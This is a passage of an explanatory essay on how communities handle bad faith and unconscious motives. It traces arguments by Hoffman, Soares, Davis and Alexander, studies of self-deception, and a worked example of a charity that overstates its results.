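Hoffman had moved in the same direction within a week of publishing his essay. The lawyer who had questioned him about mens rea suggested telling the other person that you have begun to doubt their good faith, giving your reasons and asking for an explanation. Hoffman thought it better to "taboo" the phrase, which is rationalist jargon for avoiding a word and spelling out what you mean by it. You could ask what effort the other person should have made to understand you, what general rule this implies, and how you know you aren't the one who should be trying harder.

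He thought such questions would also show how deep someone's bad faith went. You can get through to some people with extra work, although they may exploit your patience. Others have a mental block that no amount of work will overcome. If a community has no settled norms, he suggested asking a neutral arbiter how much effort a reasonable person would have made.

The VillageReach case shows the advantage of this approach. Accusing GiveWell of bad faith is likely to start an argument about what its staff are like. Anyone can check the claim that the charity's page on GiveWell's website leaves out GiveWell's doubts about the pilot, and GiveWell could answer it by pointing to its blog post.

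Hoffman still thought that a strong norm against accusations was unfair, because it makes critics watch their words but doesn't restrain the people who spread dishonest habits. But he also came to think that accusing individuals has limits. Hoffman (2019) wrote that people suffer from alarm fatigue, and that accusations like "This person is blatantly lying" are suited to finding the occasional bad actor. When motivated reasoning spreads from person to person, he thought critics should direct their alarm at procedures and concepts. For example, people may rely on a source in one context and treat its unreliability as common knowledge in another. If bad faith is as common as Hoffman believed, singling out one offender tells people little about the problem.

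### Soares's malefactors

Soares returned to the subject in early 2023, a few months after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and in *Enemies vs Malefactors* Soares described three theories of his state of mind. In one, Bankman-Fried consciously used effective altruism to launder his reputation while making himself rich. In another, he was committed to doing good and was ruthless and careless about regulations, but never set out to commit fraud.

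The third theory, which Soares credited partly to Oliver Habryka, was that the facts don't divide cleanly into malice and negligence. Most people who exploit a community are not explicitly malicious, even in their own minds. They drift towards whatever the community can give them, and tell themselves a series of reasonable stories that don't quite fit together. Soares suggested this might be because other people are pretty good at inferring intent from subtle signals, so a conscious plan would be hard to hide. In 2017 he had stressed how easily people misread one another's intentions, but his new explanation was much closer to Hoffman's view that social intuitions are usually sound.

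In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The fraud charges required an intent to defraud, so the verdict contradicts the second theory on that point. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he was cynical about effective altruism, so the verdict leaves that question open. Someone can knowingly take his customers' money and still tell himself it is for the greater good.

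Soares proposed that communities look at patterns of harm instead of trying to settle whether someone has bad intent. He suggested the word "malefactor" for someone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever their intent, and would treat most debates about malice as recreation. He compared malefactors to journalists who seldom invent facts but often twist them, so readers who watch only for fabrication will miss most of the deception. He said he didn't know how to defend a community against malefactors without harming innocent people by mistake.

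In 2017, Soares had thought it very wrong to treat actions with bad consequences much like ill intent. Now he wanted communities to use their stronger defences against both. This was close enough to Hoffman's view that one reader found it strange to see the idea presented as new six years after Hoffman's essay. Soares still kept "enemy" for people with explicit ill intent, while Hoffman had extended "bad intent" to people without it. Soares's "malefactor" and Hoffman's "bad intent" also don't always cover the same cases. A volunteer who keeps injuring people through clumsiness is a malefactor, but has no bad intent in Hoffman's sense unless the accidents serve some purpose. A charity that always rounds its results up may be acting in bad faith by Hoffman's standard without doing enough damage to count as a malefactor.

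One reader of Soares's essay could not see how his proposal would avoid turning into a witch-hunt. Another warned that once a label leads directly to action, people will fight over whom it covers. Someone else replied that witch-hunts depend on people who mean well, so anyone who absorbed Soares's message should become more wary of witch-hunts. A further objection was that people disagree about what counts as harm. Each side in the abortion debate thinks the other is doing something monstrous, and under a rule that punished harm regardless of intent, both would seem obliged to attack. The proposal is easier to apply in a community that already agrees on what its members must not do to each other.

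Another reader thought that communities need to know people's motives to choose a remedy. In college he had raced bicycles with a man who accepted a drink from a rider on another team and then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. The person deciding whether to expel the man was so astonished that he talked to him first. The man had apparently not understood how badly he was breaking the norms. He seemed sorry and behaved much better afterwards, and his teammates learned that they had put too little effort into teaching newcomers the sport's customs. If they had looked only at his record, they might have expelled him without learning this.

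A community can still protect itself without waiting for an explanation. One commenter would excuse about two rounds of harm but stop the person at the third, even if they had sincerely fixed each earlier problem. That rule catches people who keep making new mistakes without repeating old ones. Davis's test, which checks whether an error comes back after correction, could easily miss them.

### Assuming that everyone has an angle

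Davis (2023), in *Assume Bad Faith*, recommended giving up the phrase "bad faith". He defined it as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, so a uniformed soldier who shoots at you is acting in good faith, but one who waves a white flag and then shoots is not. Davis thought hidden motives were everywhere, because people evolved to believe what benefited them, and that shunning everyone who had such motives would therefore mean shunning everybody.

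Davis's evidence was that honest disagreements end quickly. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend who has just checked the website says Friday, you change your mind immediately. He inferred that when a disagreement drags on, at least one person usually wants something besides the right answer.

He advised sticking to the arguments and discussing motives only as a last resort, when the other person is stonewalling. Even then, critics should name a specific motive. In his example, a factory owner wants to build on wetlands and an environmentalist wants to stop him, but the regulator can consider only harm to birds, so the two argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Telling the owner "You dispute the bird studies because you want to expand" is more useful than "You are acting in bad faith", because he can deny that specific motive, or admit it and start to bargain.

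Someone replied to Davis that bad faith, as ordinarily defined, has to be intentional. In a business negotiation, everyone expects both sides to pursue their own interests, and good faith only limits how they may do so. Someone with a self-serving bias can therefore still make a mistake in good faith. The reply is right about ordinary usage, but it barely weakens Davis's advice, which doesn't depend on the term. One reviewer of his essay raised a more practical problem. People tell each other to assume good faith because quarrels tend to escalate, and Davis had said little about how to stop that. The reviewer thought people could prevent escalation without believing anything false, by keeping in mind that they may have misread the other person.

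Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, later argued in "Truth or Dare" that people tend to bring about the exploitation or kindness they expect. He told readers not to trust Davis about productive discourse, because Davis's defensive habits destroyed the chance of building something better. Davis (2026), in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, answered that trust helps people share chores, where their interests partly conflict, but is a poor way to find out what is true.

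Davis imagined Jade, who mistakes a fifth of grey objects for green, and Ruby, who mistakes a fifth for red. If they cooperate by accepting each other's observations, they will agree that a fifth of the objects are green and a fifth are red, when all of them are grey. To get the right answer, one of them has to refuse to go along with the other, and instead fetch a colour chart.

Several readers denied that lasting disagreement shows dishonesty. People may not have time to share all their evidence, for instance, or some of it may be secret. One reader pointed out that two honest people will fail to agree if one wrongly believes the other is a scammer. The suspicion then causes the disagreement, and anyone who followed Davis's inference would take it as a sign that the suspicion was right.

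## Unconscious motives between conflict theory and mistake theory

Davis and his critics were arguing about why disagreements last. Scott Alexander had compared two general answers in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 24 January 2018, nine months after Hoffman's essay. He was trying to work out how a Marxist might answer a magazine article that accused Marxists of ignoring the technical problems of government, and wasn't replying to Hoffman. Other writers later connected the two essays when they found that unconscious motives make Alexander's distinction hard to apply.

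Alexander took the distinction from a Reddit commenter, no_bear_so_low. Mistake theory is the view that political disagreement comes mainly from mistakes about how to reach shared goals. Its supporters think of the state as a sick patient and of themselves as doctors arguing about the cure. Conflict theory is the view that disagreement comes mainly from opposed interests, so politics is more like a war, for example between the rich and the poor.

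Mistake theorists value debate because each side may know something the other doesn't. Conflict theorists expect little from it. In their view, if you debate with your boss whether you deserve a raise, the result will depend mostly on how much power each of you has. Mistake theorists think conflict theorists have failed to understand something and need to be taught, while conflict theorists see mistake theorists as opponents to defeat.

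Alexander then divided each view in two. Easy mistake theorists blame stupid people making simple errors, while hard mistake theorists think the questions are difficult, as with the contradictory studies of the minimum wage. Easy conflict theorists blame villains, while hard conflict theorists see a clash between understandable aims, such as ending poverty through industry and preserving traditional cultures. Alexander admitted that he had wrongly treated conflict theorists as making an easy mistake. Though less sure than before, he still thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general. *In defence of conflict theory* (Richard Ngo, 2018) disputes this judgement.

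Some of the best objections came from readers whom Alexander quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*. To explain why mistake theorists care about free speech, he had imagined a hospital owned by the drug company Pfizer, which fires doctors for prescribing its rivals' medicines and suppresses studies of side effects. One reader answered that this was as clear a case for conflict theory as anyone could imagine, since a powerful company was controlling medical advice for its own benefit. Alexander agreed that this seemed right. The doctors who keep their jobs might still be completely sincere, because the local medical school has taught them nothing about other companies' drugs.

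### A sincere charity with flattering figures

In the same follow-up, Alexander said he had caricatured both views equally. His mistake theorists would have to believe that tobacco executives deny the link with cancer because they honestly read the health statistics differently. He meant this to sound ridiculous, but on Hoffman's view it could be partly true. An executive might honestly read the statistics differently because his salary depends on it. He would then be acting adversarially on a mistaken belief.

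Alexander's original essay barely allows for someone with unconscious motives. His conflict theorists say that white racists aren't mistaken about anything, because they correctly see that white supremacy keeps them on top. He briefly comes closer to Hoffman's case when his conflict theorists say that the best of their opponents protect their own neutrality without realising that neutrality favours the powerful.

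Suppose a charity gives reading lessons to 100 children. The 60 who finish the course gain an average of 12 months of reading progress, and the 40 who drop out gain an average of 2. The average for all 100 is 8 months, but the charity reports 12 because its staff count only the children who finished. They sincerely think this is fair, and the higher figure brings in more of the donations that pay their salaries. Then a donor writes to point out the problem.

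| Explanation | Why the figure is too high | What the staff do when told | Next year's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mistake | They forgot about the dropouts | Thank the donor and publish 8 | New errors are as likely to hurt the charity as to help it |
| Hard mistake | It is difficult to know how to count dropouts | Argue, and change their minds as evidence comes in | Closer to the truth |
| Conflict | They want the money and know what they are doing | Stall or attack the donor, unless donors can punish them | As flattering as they can get away with |
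| Unconscious motive | Nobody looked for faults in a pleasing number | Perhaps apologise and publish 8 | A different error that also favours the charity |

A sincere apology fits both the first and last explanations, so the donor would need Davis's test of repeated correction to tell them apart.

The donor could tell deliberate lying from self-deception by looking at decisions the staff make for themselves. If they tell donors the children gained 12 months but order next year's books for children who gained 8, they know the true figure. If they order books that are too hard, they have probably fooled themselves as well.

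The remedies differ too. An explanation would be enough for an easy mistake, and a threat to withdraw donations might be enough for a lie. If the staff are deceiving themselves, an explanation may correct one number without changing the habit that produced it. It would help more to agree on which children to count before the lessons start, so that nobody can choose the method after seeing the results.

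### Why people might deceive themselves

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that evolution may favour self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others, even though it also leads them to waste money on the wrong books. Someone who doesn't know he is misleading others won't give himself away, even if they are good at spotting liars. Soares later guessed that a conscious plan to exploit a community would be hard to conceal, which relies on much the same idea.

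Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested part of this with 306 people. Participants watched short videos of a man, stopping whenever they liked, and then wrote about him. Some had an incentive to present him as likeable, others had an incentive to present him as unlikeable, and a third group gave their own impression. The videos showed his good behaviour first to some participants and his bad behaviour first to others. People who had to make him look likeable stopped sooner if they saw the good behaviour first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The charity's staff do something similar if they stop checking once they reach a figure they like.

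The experimenters did not control what each writer came to believe, so writers who happened to find better arguments might have persuaded both themselves and their readers. *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) addressed this problem in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants did a difficult mental task, and the researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately, this half overrated their performance more than the rest did. The researchers also gave partly random feedback that raised or lowered people's confidence, and those whose confidence it raised became more persuasive.

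Together, the experiments support the claim that having a reason to persuade others can change what people sincerely believe, and that this change can help them. They do not show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. The participants were strangers doing short tasks for small rewards, and nobody repeatedly corrected them, so the results are weak evidence of how long such beliefs last in an organisation whose income depends on them.

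### Who to blame and what to fix

In *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime*, published on her blog Aceso Under Glass in August 2019, Elizabeth compares avoiding blame to avoiding taxes. A programmer can often avoid a high tax by working remotely from another state, but a teacher has to be near the classroom, so taxes aimed at the wealthy tend to miss the people with the most freedom to rearrange their lives. Similarly, she argues, powerful people can avoid blame by having others do the harm that benefits them.

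A commenter on LessWrong distrusted the whole approach because it seemed to be about whom readers should be angry at, and preferred to treat the examples as principal-agent problems, in which one person acts on another's behalf but has different interests. Someone else answered with a story about Alice, who has power over Bob and half-deceives herself into thinking it is right to take his resources. Bob tries to organise people against her. Charlie tells him that Alice has only made a reasoning error and will stop once he explains it to her. Bob gets angry, and suspects that Charlie is either secretly helping Alice or strikingly oblivious.

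The commenter thought that Charlie was wrong to use a mistake theory about Alice, but that the quarrel between Bob and Charlie was itself a mistake. He had stopped dividing people into conflict theorists and mistake theorists, and instead applied the labels to explanations of particular disagreements. This helps with the charity example, because a donor can then say both that the staff misunderstand their own results and that their interests influence the misunderstanding. But the donor still can't tell from this which explanation is true. The commenter acknowledged that the two theories are hard to separate, partly because lies and unconscious biases are hard to separate.

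Another reader noticed that people can disguise a conflict theory as a mistake theory. Instead of saying that an opponent is grabbing power, they say that unconscious biases make him think whatever gives him power is right. The accusation is much the same, but mistake theorists will find it more acceptable. Hoffman's critics could say that he did the reverse by describing a bias in the language of bad intent.

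The commenters also disagreed about how to classify mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested people produce good results. It seems to belong to conflict theory if that means self-interest drives disagreement. But if conflict theory means that bad people cause bad things and deserve punishment, mechanism design belongs with mistake theory, because it treats bad behaviour as a technical problem. Readers had raised the same difficulty in 2018 about public choice theory, which studies politicians and officials as self-interested people. Alexander answered that conflict theory and mistake theory both recognise selfish interests, but he thought public choice was closer to mistake theory because its supporters try to manage the rules of political conflicts, while conflict theorists try to win the conflicts.

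That answer works only while people can agree on the rules, and another commenter pointed out that the choice of rules is often political too. James Buchanan, a founder of public choice theory, wanted laws to require unanimous consent, and his critics said this would protect a privileged minority from the majority. The charity could have a similar dispute, on a smaller scale, over hiring an outside evaluator. An evaluator would catch flattering errors whether or not the staff were aware of them, which is a great advantage of fixing incentives. But the staff have a motive to conclude that evaluators are too expensive, and they may sincerely believe it.

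### Scribes and actors

The commenter who disliked Elizabeth's approach thought that blaming bad people stops readers from thinking clearly, even when the blame is deserved. The commenter who told the story about Alice wanted to keep such explanations available but use them sparingly, because he saw them as a limited shared resource. His view resembles Soares's worry about burning the commons.

A third participant objected that accurate talk about conflict helps a community know whom to trust. If people mention only mistake theories because conflict theories are taboo, their readers will be misled. Someone replied that readers who know about the taboo can correct for it. The objector was about 75% confident they could do this themselves, but only after spending more than 100 hours on the subject, and thought the average reader of the site would succeed less than half the time.

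The objector also offered a conflict theory of why these discussions go wrong. On this theory, people's errors tend to favour their own side or please whoever has local power, rather than being random, so people carry on the conflict while appearing to describe it.

This argument drew on a distinction Hoffman had made shortly before his essay on bad intent, in *Actors and scribes, words and deeds*. Scribes use words mainly to describe things, and actors use them mainly to have an effect. When friends at a gym shout "One more!" at someone lifting weights, they are helping him do another lift, not reporting how many remain. Hoffman saw nothing wrong with this, but he warned that speech can look like description when its function is to produce a feeling or an action. He thought this was possible because children learn to copy how others use words before they understand what the words are for.

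The defender of sparing use largely accepted the argument. He added that actors have an incentive to pass for scribes, so even in a room full of scribes, people may distrust anyone who raises a conflict theory. Self-deception makes the problem worse, because an actor may believe that he is a scribe. The charity's staff think they are reporting how well children read, so asking them whether they mean to inform donors won't show whether they are scribes or actors. Their critics can be wrong about themselves too. A donor who enjoys catching charities out may believe he is only checking the figures.

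### Alexander's later view

Alexander returned to the subject in 2025 with *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*. He now defined conflict theory more narrowly, as the belief that political disagreements come from material interests, and argued that those interests are usually too weak to explain what people do. For example, someone who earns $1 million a year might save $50,000 from a tax cut. If a million rich people are already campaigning for it, his help makes almost no difference, and if nobody is, he can't win alone, so a selfish person would enjoy his free time instead of campaigning.

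Alexander's main example was a 2017 limit on how much state and local tax Americans could deduct from their federal taxes. He estimated that it cost well-off professionals in high-tax states about 5% of their salaries, yet they hardly protested. By contrast, people argue bitterly about vaccines, although almost nobody on either side stands to gain from being wrong. He concluded that people mostly support positions that make them feel good about themselves, for instance by humiliating experts who have looked down on them.

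Alexander called this process at least half-unconscious. Opponents of vaccines may admit that they enjoy their political enemies' anger, but he believed them when they said they thought vaccines didn't work, partly because nobody would give their child measles just to annoy someone. He classed this as motivated reasoning, an ordinary bias that strong enough evidence can overcome. His climate change example is less encouraging. Sceptics first denied that the world was warming, then denied that humans caused it, and then said it wasn't bad enough to stop. Alexander thought each position annoyed liberal experts about equally, so sceptics could give one up and still enjoy annoying them. If he is right, they behaved like a charity that corrects one flattering figure and then publishes another.

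The argument about the tax cut also applies poorly to charities. One rich man among a million gains almost nothing by campaigning for the cut, but if a charity with five employees raises an extra $100,000 by overstating its results, the money pays for their jobs. Material interests may therefore explain little about how millions vote but a good deal about what a small organisation tells its donors.
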